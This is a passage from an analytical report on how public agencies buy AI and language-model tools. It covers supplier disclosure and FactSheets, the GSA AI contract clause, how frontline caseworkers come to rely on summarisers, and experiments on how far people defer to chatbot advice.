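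Still, a better tender would do more than the study's conclusion suggests. If the county's contract for its case-management software had required the supplier to announce new AI features and let the county switch them off, as Eslami and colleagues recommend, the supplier would have had to announce the summariser, and the county could have switched it off. Better clauses in shared contracts would have a wider effect. If four in five state contracts go through one programme, a lead state that improves its clauses improves them for everyone who joins later. Current clauses leave plenty of room for improvement. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, and only 2.4 per cent dealt with fairness or accountability.

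### Buying a continuing service

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined what happens to contract terms when an agency takes a quicker route to buying. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 purchases at four agencies, involving 44 contracts and agreements. GAO chose the cases for variety, so they cannot show how common any practice is. Several, such as a program that matches travellers' faces at airports, do not involve language models.

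Most of the contracts that GAO reviewed were for services, in which the supplier provides the AI and its output continuously, usually under a licence to use software that the supplier runs. GAO thinks buying a service is often the better choice, because a model can become less reliable over time and needs regular checks. Officials who ran some of the most sophisticated systems told GAO that the quality of the supplier's service mattered more for results than the quality of the algorithm.

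A service makes an agency dependent in a way that a product does not. An office that bought a word processor on a disc in 1998 could keep using it for years after paying for it. When a county stops paying for a language model service that writes summaries, the service stops working, and the staff who know how to keep the summaries accurate work for the supplier.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted a language model to help communities draft plans to reduce damage from natural disasters. A new contract would have taken too long for its deadlines, so officials placed an order under an existing one. That contract limited the AI terms they could add, and they could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award to improve it. A second FEMA programme, which uses AI to assess disaster damage from images, had not obtained certain data rights when it signed its contract,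 so officials could not share the model's results with their partners in disaster recovery, which were other federal bodies and the states.

Officials have reason to hurry. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that awarding a contract under the normal rules can take two years, and by then a developer may have replaced the model several times. An agency in FEMA's position has to choose between buying a tool this year on old terms and waiting for better terms on one that may be obsolete. GAO made the modest recommendation that the four agencies collect the lessons of each purchase, including useful contract clauses, for the next team to use. None had been doing this systematically, and all four agreed with the recommendation.

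### Spending and concentration

Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* puts the potential value of US federal AI contracts at 91.8 billion dollars in 2026, up from 4.6 billion in 2024. Potential value is the most the government could pay if it used every option in every contract. It had committed 7.2 billion. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9 per cent of the potential value, according to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* It also held 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, which discusses the same analysis. The Department of Health and Human Services, which helps to pay for child welfare across the country, had 138 million dollars, or about 0.15 per cent of the potential value. Because the total is almost entirely for defense, it is a poor measure of how far welfare offices depend on AI companies.

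The totals also depend on how contracts are counted. Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, the first paper in the series, counted contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their description. If the later papers use the same method, they would miss a federal tool like the county's summariser, because the contract description would mention only case management. That may be why the 2026 analysis found AI contracts at just 28 of 441 federal agencies, although central deals offered chatbots to all of them during that period.

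*Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), by GovWin IQ, a firm that tracks government contracts, reports that agencies committed 5.6 billion dollars over three years, or nearly 1.9 billion a year, with growth of only 6 per cent. Brookings gives only 355 million for 2024, although its figure of 966 per cent growth to 7.2 billion in 2026 implies a starting point of about 675 million. Both 2024 figures are far below GovWin's yearly average, so part of the growth Brookings found may come from agencies writing "AI" in more of their contract descriptions.

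Spending is a poor measure of dependence on language models. Under the federal deals that cost an agency one dollar, every employee of a department could use a chatbot daily and add only one dollar to the total. British public bodies had spent 573 million pounds on AI contracts by August 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to Open Contracting Partnership. That figure also leaves out free pilots and AI features built into other software.

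Lists of suppliers have a different limitation, because a contract names the company that sends the invoice and can hide the developer behind it. The ten largest suppliers on the Electronic Privacy Information Center's list held contracts potentially worth over 715 million dollars. This looks like concentration, but the repeat suppliers that Kim and Kesari name are Deloitte, Accenture and Pondera, none of which develops the leading language models. Concentration is easier to see in the cloud computing that these systems run on. The Next Web (2026) reports that 95 per cent of British central and local public bodies bought from the very large cloud companies in 2023/24, or 99 per cent when software that runs on those companies' machines is included. Of 17.7 billion pounds spent with major technology suppliers, 9.9 billion went to the cloud companies or their resellers.

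Counting an agency's AI tools by the model they run on gives a better measure of its dependence on developers. Ten of the eleven AI tools at the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government, ran on models from US companies, according to its answer to a freedom-of-information request reported by Computer Weekly. The department withheld its plans for handling an outage.

Where a model comes from matters because an agency's access to it can depend on a foreign government as well as on a company. In July 2026 a House of Commons committee pointed to American limits on the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI and warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

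The figure of ten out of eleven does not show how dependent the department is. If the tools draft routine emails and can switch to a rival model after an afternoon's work, suddenly losing access would be a nuisance. But if one of them sorts correspondence that the department no longer has the staff to read, and its instructions suit only one developer's model, losing it could stop the work for weeks. That one tool would matter more than the other ten together. There can be good security reasons to keep an outage plan secret, but the plan would show which tools the Cabinet Office could replace, how quickly, and whether anyone has tried.

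## What suppliers tell agencies, and what contracts let them withhold

An agency can plan for losing a tool only if it knows which model the tool runs on, and it usually has to ask. The hypothetical county office would want to know which developer's model writes its summaries and what text the developer trained it on. It would also want to know how often summaries leave out something important, whether that happens more to some families than to others, whether the supplier uses the county's case notes to improve its product, and whether anyone will warn the county before the model changes. Some suppliers answer such questions willingly, but many don't, and few contracts require them to.

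### Clauses that limit what an agency can learn

Trade secrecy law protects business information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. Suppliers to the seven US cities that Johnson and colleagues studied often cited intellectual property when they refused basic requests, including questions in the cities' own requests for proposals. Buyers sometimes write this protection into their own terms. In June 2026 GSA proposed a contract clause for language models that would not require suppliers to disclose source code, model parameters or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Withholding the parameters does a county little harm, since nobody there could learn anything useful from them. The exemption for trade secrets is more troublesome because the supplier is the first to decide what counts as one, and might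 well include a list of the facts that its summariser most often omits.

Under a confidentiality clause, the supplier hands over information and the agency promises not to pass it on. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the draft before the June version, would have entitled the government to many documents on request, including known biases, limitations and performance figures. It would also have barred the government from sharing confidential material, which "must not be disclosed by the Government absent specific legal requirements". An agency under such a clause can learn that a tool performs badly and be unable to warn other agencies. The county's managers might know the tool's error rate, but the mother whose file it summarised could see that rate only if a law required disclosure.

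Suppliers and cities both prefer to start from contract templates written by their own lawyers. All seven cities had a template for IT purchases, with minimum rules on data security and a claim to the city's own data. The supplier's terms apply by default when nobody negotiates, as with free tools and card purchases. Cities can also miss terms in contracts they have signed. One city that was struggling to reach its supplier discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

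Few contract terms deal with explaining the product. In the state AI contracts that Kim and Kesari classified, 77 per cent of provisions were boilerplate and 5.3 per cent dealt with transparency.

A supplier could also forbid its customers to test a tool themselves or to publish the results. Johnson and colleagues describe no city that had signed such a term, so we can't tell from their study how common such terms are. They did find that suppliers often refused to hand over the model. A city could then test a tool only by feeding it cases and checking the output, though this is the most useful way to test a summariser anyway.

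An audit right entitles a customer, or an expert it appoints, to check how a system performs and inspect the supplier's records. A customer without one depends on what the supplier volunteers. One of the seven cities wanted to know whether its gunshot detectors still worked. The supplier provided neither evaluations nor advice on how to do them, so an analyst and her colleagues devised their own measures. Four of the 19 interviewees described evaluations like this, and one of them preferred this approach because the city could choose what to measure. Seven thought suppliers should do the evaluations. But Johnson and colleagues point out that companies are unwilling to report results that make their products look bad.

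If the contract does not require notice, the supplier can change the product at any time. Six interviewees said they had struggled to switch off AI features that suppliers had added to software their cities could not do without. It is harder to notice when a supplier replaces the model behind an existing feature. Developers announce model retirements to their own customers, who may be suppliers rather than agencies. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) notes that Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November, 61 days later. If the county's supplier had built on that model, the supplier would have had two months to test a replacement, but the county would have had only the notice its contract gave it, possibly none.

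### What seven cities asked for

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 officials and heard many accounts of refusal. The table shows how many officials reported each kind. Some officials work for the same city, so these are not counts of cities.

| What the city wanted | Interviewees reporting a refusal |
|---|---|
| The model or its training data | No number given, but "often" |
| To know whether the training data included copyrighted material | 2 |
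| To know whether the supplier would train its models on city data | 2 |
| Accuracy figures for each demographic group | 3 |
| Data that the supplier held on city employees or residents | 3 |
| To keep city data out of AI training | 3 |
| To opt out of new AI features | 2 |

The refusal to break down accuracy by group may be the most serious for a welfare office. Suppose a summariser gets 90 per cent of its summaries right overall. If four in five summaries are for families who speak English at home, and the tool gets 95 per cent of those right, it gets only 70 per cent of the rest right. A supplier could truthfully report the 90 per cent, and the county would not see the gap.

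One city required a review before any AI purchase. When the official in charge of the decision asked a supplier for basic information about how well its model performed, the supplier said this was proprietary. That was an "unacceptable answer" under the city's policy, so she refused the purchase. The city was medium-sized, with between 200,000 and 500,000 residents, so its size can't have given her the confidence to refuse. Reviewers elsewhere who could only advise could not refuse a purchase.

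A review before purchase does not change contracts that a city has already signed. The same official was one of the three who reported that a supplier would not let the city keep its data out of AI training. A city in this position can stop paying, as one did with Zoom because its staff were uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Leaving a video-call service is fairly easy because there are substitutes, but leaving the software that holds every child protection file in the county would be much harder.

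Johnson and colleagues did not interview suppliers, so these accounts come from one side. Some officials praised suppliers who had been open with them. One company that sold autonomous drones explained where its technology was inaccurate, and the city rewrote its rules so that nobody would fly them there. But the researchers heard many more stories about suppliers who would not cooperate.

### The GovAI FactSheet

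The GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments whose questions and contract clauses several cities have copied, tried to solve the problem by giving every supplier the same form, the AI FactSheet. It has 23 open-ended questions about topics such as a system's purpose, training data and performance. Hundreds of suppliers and more than 300 public bodies have used it. Companies must complete one to join the coalition, which keeps a public, searchable registry of the results.

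In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 FactSheets that suppliers had completed by October 2025 and interviewed ten public employees and nine people from supplier companies. Two researchers scored the sheets from 1 to 3 using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. A score of 1 meant a sheet contained little or no relevant information on a topic.

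Suppliers did best at explaining what their tools were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score. Seven sheets gave a good account of the training data. On that question, 22 got the lowest score and another ten the middle one, usually because they named a type of data without explaining where it came from or whom it described. One company wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

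Suppliers reported performance just as poorly. Twenty-one sheets contained no results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Suppliers that gave numbers often left out what they had tested. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without stating which questions it had asked or what it accepted as a correct response. No supplier reported a test on a public dataset, so a city could not use the sheets to compare two products.

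Some suppliers used the form to advertise. One promised "always-available, tireless, and patient support". Another answered the question about performance with a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which would appeal to a manager with a tight budget but does not measure whether the reports are accurate. Some buyers did not want technical detail. A finance specialist for one city did not care how a program worked, only how it solved the problem.

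The 39 products included tools for processing building permits and detecting run-down areas, so the scores don't measure language models alone. They probably overstate how open the market is, since a company that prefers to disclose nothing has no reason to fill in the form unless it wants to join the coalition or sell to its members. A procurement officer would also learn less from the sheets than two specialists did. One official told Johnson and colleagues about asking suppliers for a statistical measure of accuracy and then having no idea whether the answer was good.

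Kuehnert and colleagues took part in the coalition's meetings and worked with its leaders on the study, but they advised it not to certify products based on the FactSheet alone. They think the sheet is more useful for starting a conversation. If a supplier writes that it handles bias through "a mandatory human review process", the county can ask who does the reviewing and how many cases they overturn. A privacy specialist told them about a supplier that gave frank, imperfect answers because it trusted her city not to use them against it. They recommend judging quality through pilots, independent audits and tests, and a way for governments to tell one another how a product has worked.

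### Why suppliers hold back

Suppliers told Kuehnert and colleagues that they feared public-records laws, which let anyone request documents that a government holds. "Everything's FOIAed," said one, referring to the federal Freedom of Information Act, and added that a competitor could end up with an answer. With the coalition's public registry, nobody even needs to file a request. Small firms without lawyers worried most, and all nine suppliers interviewed worked at companies with 200 or fewer employees.

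Many suppliers also cannot answer questions about training data, because they build on a model that another company trained. If the county's supplier rents a model from OpenAI, it does not know what text OpenAI used or whether OpenAI had a licence for it. Several suppliers wanted the coalition to replace those questions with a list of common models to tick, since "everyone is using GPT". The developer has the information, but it is not party to the sale and has no reason to fill in a county's form.

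These two explanations account for the missing training data better than the missing results. A supplier that knows nothing about OpenAI's training text can still run its summariser on 200 old case files, count the errors and publish the error rate without revealing how the tool works. So when 18 companies name a measure but leave out the number, some had probably never run the test and others probably did not like the result.

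A more charitable explanation is that no single accuracy figure exists. One supplier wrote that results "totally depend on the use case", which is largely true of language models. A summariser that does well on short, tidy notes from one county may do badly on long, ungrammatical ones from another. A supplier that promised 95 per cent accuracy everywhere would mislead its customers and could face claims from those who got less. But it could still honestly report the accuracy it measured and describe the files it used.

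### The case for secrecy

A firm that builds on someone else's model owns little of its product beyond its instructions to the model, perhaps some fine-tuning, and its knowledge of the customer's work. One company's vice-president called its methods "our edge". Competitors can rent the same model, so a rival that obtained the instructions could copy much of the product cheaply. If every sale to a council meant publishing those instructions, small firms might sell to hospitals and insurers instead, leaving councils with fewer suppliers. An agency that wants to avoid depending on a few large companies has reason to prevent that.

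Suppliers also object to promising things they don't control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products to the US government and mostly use or adapt other companies' models, makes this objection in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026). GSA's June draft would have required them to certify, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether a model had been configured to comply with foreign laws, which developers typically don't tell their customers. The Coalition asked GSA to excuse a contractor whenever the developer refused to cooperate. The Coalition is an interested party, but its complaint matches what much smaller suppliers told Kuehnert and colleagues.

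The association also feared that a company could lose its own reference texts and methods without payment. Under the June draft, the government would own everything the model produced under the contract, even output that drew on material the contractor had brought with it.

These are good reasons to keep instructions, code and reference material out of public view, but much weaker reasons to hide error rates, the name of the underlying model or how a supplier uses case notes. A competitor gains little from learning that a product sends its text to Google. An agency can also read sensitive documents under a confidentiality clause, which protects the supplier from rivals but keeps clients and researchers uninformed.

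### Model contracts

The GovAI Coalition's vendor agreement is a set of clauses that a city can attach to any contract. The supplier agrees to have a plan for AI incidents, repair any damage they cause, and give the government a way to monitor and audit the tool. Nobody in the seven-city study reported how often suppliers accept these terms, and several interviewees had dealt with suppliers who would not amend their contracts at all.

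Public buyers in the European Union also have voluntary model contract clauses, with a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for the rest. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their main design choices, which gives a European agency some legal backing that an American county lacks. It is unsettled whether requiring disclosure produces better information. Kuehnert and colleagues leave that question to future research, and warn lawmakers that mandatory disclosure could suffer from the same bad incentives as voluntary disclosure.

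Kim and Kesari propose that American states require suppliers to complete a fact sheet as a condition of winning and renewing a contract. The timing is sensible because suppliers have the most reason to cooperate before a contract is signed. Judging by the 39 sheets, though, a state would learn little from the completed forms. The coalition mostly checks that a sheet is complete and leaves each government to judge the quality of the answers. A state that adopted the proposal would need narrower questions than the coalition's, such as how many of 200 sample summaries contained a serious omission, and someone to read the answers.

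### The federal clause

The US government buys far more than any city, so its AI clause gives an idea of what a strong buyer can obtain. GSA circulated a first version in January 2026 and another in March, and opened a formal public comment period in June, according to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm. The March draft would have answered most of the county's questions. Contractors had to list every AI system they used within 30 days of winning a contract. They could not train models on government data. The government could test a system as its own staff used it, "at any time using its own benchmarks". Before replacing a model, the contractor had to make a reasonable effort to let the government try the new one alongside the old, for 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. GSA's text overrode any of the supplier's ordinary terms that conflicted with it.

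Industry objected twice. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes the main complaints in the more than 75 comments GSA received on the June draft. Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected to flow-down, the requirement that a contractor write the government's terms into its agreements with its suppliers. The publisher of an open-weight model may never learn that a government contractor has downloaded it, and so could not accept those terms. Nvidia argued that the rule would therefore shut open models out of federal contracts. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed several of the June changes but also called flow-down to the developers of open-weight models unworkable (PSC, 2026).

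The final text appeared at the end of September. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that it included changes industry groups had requested. The table shows how the clause changed between March and September.

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, except common commercial products and incidental uses | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature, including document and productivity tools |
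| Firms behind the contractor | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four kinds of firm | Duties only for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Foreign models | Forbidden | Preference for US-controlled models | Contractors need not pass foreign-control rules on to fully open models |
| Contractor's bill after termination for cause | Reasonable costs of removing the system, no limit | Capped, and only after written notice | Capped at 25 per cent of the order |

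Industry got much of what it wanted on liability and flow-down. Nvidia had argued that obligations should follow the data, and under the final text a developer that never receives government data has no obligations. The clause distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones, whose makers also publish the training data and code (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The relief from foreign-control rules applies to fully open models, so Switzerland's Apertus would probably qualify, but China's DeepSeek V3 would not because its training data is not public.

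Buyers also gained from the final text. The June draft exempted language models inside common products such as word processors, but the final text expressly covers document and productivity tools, through which many language models reach government staff. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that the clause overrides click-through terms, the kind employees accept without reading. Contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

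However, the promises that would tell an agency most about a model are weak. According to Zava, the final text keeps the trial period for a new model, still subject to "reasonable efforts". The government can still run its own tests on the system its staff use, but the contractor need only make its best efforts to provide the means, which the March draft had simply required. If a developer further up the supply chain changes the model, the contractor must tell the government within five business days of hearing about it and try to arrange early access to the replacement. If a change makes a model less accurate or weakens its safeguards, the contractor must tell the government within seven days of noticing, so the deadline may never start for a contractor that doesn't check for such changes.

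The clause also requires contractors to summarise what a system did to reach an answer, such as the sources it searched, as far as the system records it. GSA warns in the text that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". An auditor could use the summary to find out which case notes a summariser had retrieved, but not why it left out the bus line that had stopped running.

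Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, collected reactions to the final version. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it a significant improvement in the protection of government data. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, was pleased that it now protects information that exists only because the government used the tool, such as a log that could show an outsider what an office was working on. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thought parts of it could keep technology companies out of the public market. Critics from civil society were more concerned about the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which is part of a separate argument about "unbiased" AI.

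GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its own purchasing regulations without first going through formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026, and officials may add it to existing ones. GSA also planned to add it to its government-wide schedule contracts, which agencies use to order standard products, in an update due on 6 November. A formal rule will follow, with another round of comments, but has no date yet.

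The clause could cover some local governments, since federal law allows states and counties to buy information technology through GSA's schedules, and the March draft defined "the government" to include every body with that right. The county got its summariser through a contract with a software firm, so it would have to negotiate similar terms itself. Zava recommends that private buyers copy the structure when they renew a contract, and a county could do the same. To make use of a 30-day trial, it would need to have its own test ready, such as fifty old files with checked summaries.

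## What frontline workers know and how they come to rely on the tools

If the county office tested its summariser on fifty old files, it would learn how often the tool leaves out something important. The analyst who counted the omissions, the manager who asked for the test and perhaps the director would see the result. The caseworkers who use the summariser every day would hear about it only if one of those people thought to tell them.

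### From the contract to the desk

People in an agency know less about a tool the further they are from its supplier. In the hypothetical county, the supplier knows the hidden instruction and the results of whatever tests it ran. The IT office has the contract and perhaps a fact sheet. The managers saw a demonstration, and the caseworkers had half an hour of training on where to click.

A caseworker's supervisor can tell her whether she must check a summary before saving it, but probably not why this one left out the bus line. If the tool accepts questions, she could ask it how accurate it is, but it would produce a plausible answer that isn't based on any measurement. To check the summary without anyone's cooperation, she has to read the notes herself, which is the work the county bought the tool to avoid.

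Kawakami and colleagues give the best account of how this looks from inside an agency, although they spoke to only two frontline workers and two leaders of frontline teams. The leaders and developers thought that workers distrusted AI because they did not understand it, and leaders said they had to "convince" workers. One developer believed that workers feared for their jobs and that reassuring them did not help.

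One worker who had helped to pilot a tool was tired of hearing that she only had to push a button. The tool depended on caseworkers recording the same facts in the same way for every family, and nobody had counted that as work. At another agency, developers had wanted to fill in this information automatically but did not control the software that held the records.

Agencies consulted workers late in development. Some asked frontline leaders whether a model's most heavily weighted factors made sense, and some asked workers to try out a nearly finished tool. Workers had no say in what the model should predict or whether they could depart from its advice. One worker said that colleagues in the pilot went through the motions. She thought they might have lacked time to evaluate the tool, not known what feedback the developers wanted, or been afraid of insulting them.

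Those developers appear to have worked for the agency. If so, the workers' lack of knowledge was not due to a company's trade secrets, and caseworkers can know very little about a tool even when their own colleagues built it. Buying tools makes this worse because managers may not know much about them either. At the city government in the study, one employee's project was to find out where the city was using AI.

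### Who decides on adoption

Caseworkers who doubt a tool are less able to stop it than directors are, and are more likely to be given a presentation about it. One agency in the study by Kawakami and colleagues had built a risk score for reports of child maltreatment. A director asked what the score would have done to her own family when she was a teenage parent from a minority group, and the agency never used it. The manager who told the story thought she was mistaken, because the score would have rated her family as very low risk. He may have been right, but her doubts counted because of her position. Interviewees said such doubts were widespread among frontline workers, but leaders treated those workers' doubts as a communication problem.

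When an agency buys a tool, decisions about it move further from frontline workers. Leon, Eslami and colleagues (2025), in an early version of the seven-city study, concluded that old purchasing rules determine who has power over such a tool. Inside the agency, influence may go to people who can talk to both operational managers and analysts. *Navigating Power Dynamics in the Public Sector through AI-driven Algorithmic Decision-Making*, which draws on 30 interviews in a large public institution, describes tension between these two groups and the growing influence of "hybrid" in-house analysts.

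Consulting people more often would not necessarily give them more influence. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, studied 22 documents about three American systems, including the child maltreatment score used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They argue that agencies record input that fits a form, such as attendance figures and coded comments, while demands not to use a system at all disappear from the record. The Allegheny agency settled the main choices during procurement, before it consulted the community. The documents concern residents, but Pandey and Saxena see a similar pattern in how employers treat frontline workers' expertise. They chose the three cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases can't show how common the pattern is.

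Their historical comparison is more useful for a welfare office. Participatory design, the practice of involving users in designing a system, grew partly out of Scandinavian labour politics. The UTOPIA project produced a legal agreement backed by a trade union that did not answer to the employer. A caseworker on a county's AI committee usually has no such backing, so the county can go ahead without acting on her comments.

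### The Houston teachers

Public employees fought a company's secret formula in court well before language models reached their offices. From the 2011–12 school year, Houston's school district scored its teachers with software from the SAS Institute, a statistics company. Its value-added scores estimated a teacher's contribution by comparing pupils' progress in tests with the progress a statistical model predicted. The scores made up a significant part of teachers' evaluations until 2015–16, and the district could dismiss teachers over them, according to Education Week (2017). SAS treated its algorithm as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could see how it calculated the scores. Courthouse News reports that the district nevertheless announced a goal of firing 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

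The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. It relied on due process, the constitutional rule that a government may not take away something a person is entitled to, such as a secure job, without a fair procedure. The union argued that a teacher facing dismissal had a right to hear the evidence in enough detail to show that it was wrong, and that nobody could find a mistake in a calculation they were not allowed to see. In May 2017 a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, refused to dismiss this claim. His *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes the companies' secrecy as understandable but in tension with due process.

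The two sides settled that October, so the claim never went to trial. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard.

The ruling has a narrow reach. It came from a single trial-level judge, and a federal court in Tennessee had upheld a similar scoring system, though on a different legal question, according to Midpage's case summary of *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). It also protected the teachers because the formula had scored them, so a caseworker who uses a summariser is not in their position. The mother whose file the tool summarises is closer to the teachers' position, though she has no job to lose and may never learn that the summary exists.

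The EU's AI Act of 2024 has since added duties towards employees. Before subjecting workers to a high-risk AI system, an employer must tell them and their representatives. The people who oversee such a system must be suitably trained and able to recognise their own tendency to over-rely on it. These duties may not apply to a summariser, because the Act exempts many tools that only prepare material for a human decision. In the United States, GSA's 2026 clause gives rights to the government as a customer and leaves each agency to decide what to tell its staff.

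### Why a worker accepts the page

Even diligent, skeptical workers can come to rely too much on a tool's summaries. Suppose, using invented figures, that a caseworker needs five hours to read a file of three hundred entries and two minutes to read its summary. If one summary in twenty has a serious omission, she will spend on average a hundred hours reading full files for each omission she finds. If the rate is one in two hundred, she will spend a thousand. Nobody has told her which rate applies, and her other families are waiting, so she reads the summary and moves on. Each of these decisions is defensible, but the omissions still reach the record.

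Six German officials, each from a different agency, described the same shortage of time in interviews for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), by Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner. Staff outside the digital units often had heavy workloads and limited technical skills, so supervising an imperfect tool felt like one more burden. The agencies mostly reviewed a system when something changed, such as when a new project started, and did little checking after approving it.

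Once a caseworker saves the summary, it sits in the file beside notes that people wrote, and a colleague who takes over the family's case may start from it. If her court report repeats the summary's account of the three missed visits, both documents will omit the bus line, and the second will seem to confirm the first.

Workers may also expect blame for disagreeing with a tool. One worker told Kawakami and colleagues about piloting a model meant to help decide whether children in care could go home. She and her coworkers predicted that a lawyer would tell the court that the agency's own tool rated the family as fit, while they were testifying that the family was not ready. This had not happened, but the fear is reasonable, because a worker who overrides the tool and turns out to be wrong has to explain the decision alone.

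Workers do resist tools they believe to be wrong. Moon and colleagues cite several studies in which child welfare workers overrode faulty recommendations, and one in which they changed what they entered to get the result they wanted. Those tools made predictions about families the workers knew, so a worker could compare the score with her own impression. A summary is harder to resist because a caseworker who has just taken over a family's case has no impression to compare it with, and nothing in the summary shows that the February note is missing.

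### What the experiments found

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias, a special deference to machines. The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and those in the largest were civil servants. Participants saw a prediction alongside other information that contradicted it. The researchers told some of them that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. People followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, so the experiments gave no evidence of automation bias.

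Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did find that participants in the 904-person experiment were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from a person or a program. The civil servants did not do this, and the researchers suspect they were unusually alert because a scandal had just broken over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits.

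Those experiments did not involve language models. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbot advice affects people who help clients claim benefits. Between May and July 2025 they recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who averaged about four years' experience. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food assistance programme formerly called food stamps. The questions were based on common errors in real cases, and two experts checked each answer.

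A control group of 31 caseworkers worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had written the suggestions into the test in advance, which let them control how often the chatbot was right, from 53 per cent of the time for some caseworkers to 100 per cent for others.

The caseworkers who worked alone got 49 per cent of the questions right. Those with the worst chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, averaged 57 per cent, and those with the best, which were right at least 96 per cent of the time, averaged 76 per cent. Chatbots helped on average at every level of quality, and the harm came from individual wrong suggestions. The table covers the 35 questions on which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

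| Questions | Correct without a chatbot | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Correct after a right suggestion | Accuracy at which the chatbot breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 30% | 85% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 22% | 79% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 13% | 68% | 17% |
| All (35) | 38% | 19% | 73% | 36% |

The last column is a calculation from the other three. If caseworkers score a alone, w after a wrong suggestion and c after a right one, a chatbot that is right a share q of the time gives them an average of c × q + w × (1 − q). This equals a when

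q = (a − w) / (c − w)

Almost any chatbot would help caseworkers with hard questions, where they did little better than guessing, but it would have to be right more than about 81 per cent of the time on easy questions to avoid doing harm. That figure is rough because it rests on only four questions. The difference matters for an agency that buys a tool to help with difficult cases, because its staff will also see the tool's advice on things they already know.

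The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between how accurate they thought the chatbot was and its actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following its suggestions about 70 per cent of the time, and this rate did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality, so they trusted bad chatbots too much and good ones too little. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was right every time still got only 65 per cent correct, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau".

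The test was easier than office work because caseworkers did not have to write their own questions to the chatbot, but harder because the researchers asked them not to look anything up. In an office, they could check the policy manual. Nobody would lose benefits over a wrong answer, and 37 per cent of the participants failed a question designed to check whether they were paying attention. The participants advised clients and did not decide claims.

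People may hardly use such a tool in their daily work. The company Nava built a real chatbot for this purpose and evaluated it with some of the same researchers. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65 per cent of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use then declined, so few of them can have come to depend on it. A summariser is different because it appears inside software that caseworkers already have to use.

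In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight model for Colorado's labour department. The model drafted questions for unemployment claimants and their former employers. In a trial, eight adjudicators, the officials who decide claims, worked on old claims with the model in some weeks and without it in others, producing 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers then compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

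All eight adjudicators called the tool useful and said they had to edit its drafts. On average it saved them four seconds, which could easily be chance, and the reviewers saw no overall improvement in quality. Two adjudicators said the tool often suggested topics they would otherwise have missed. Their drafts improved, which closed a gap between them and their colleagues, though two people is a very small sample. The tool did not make adjudicators careless in any way the trial could detect. They sent follow-up questions in 87 per cent of claims with or without it.

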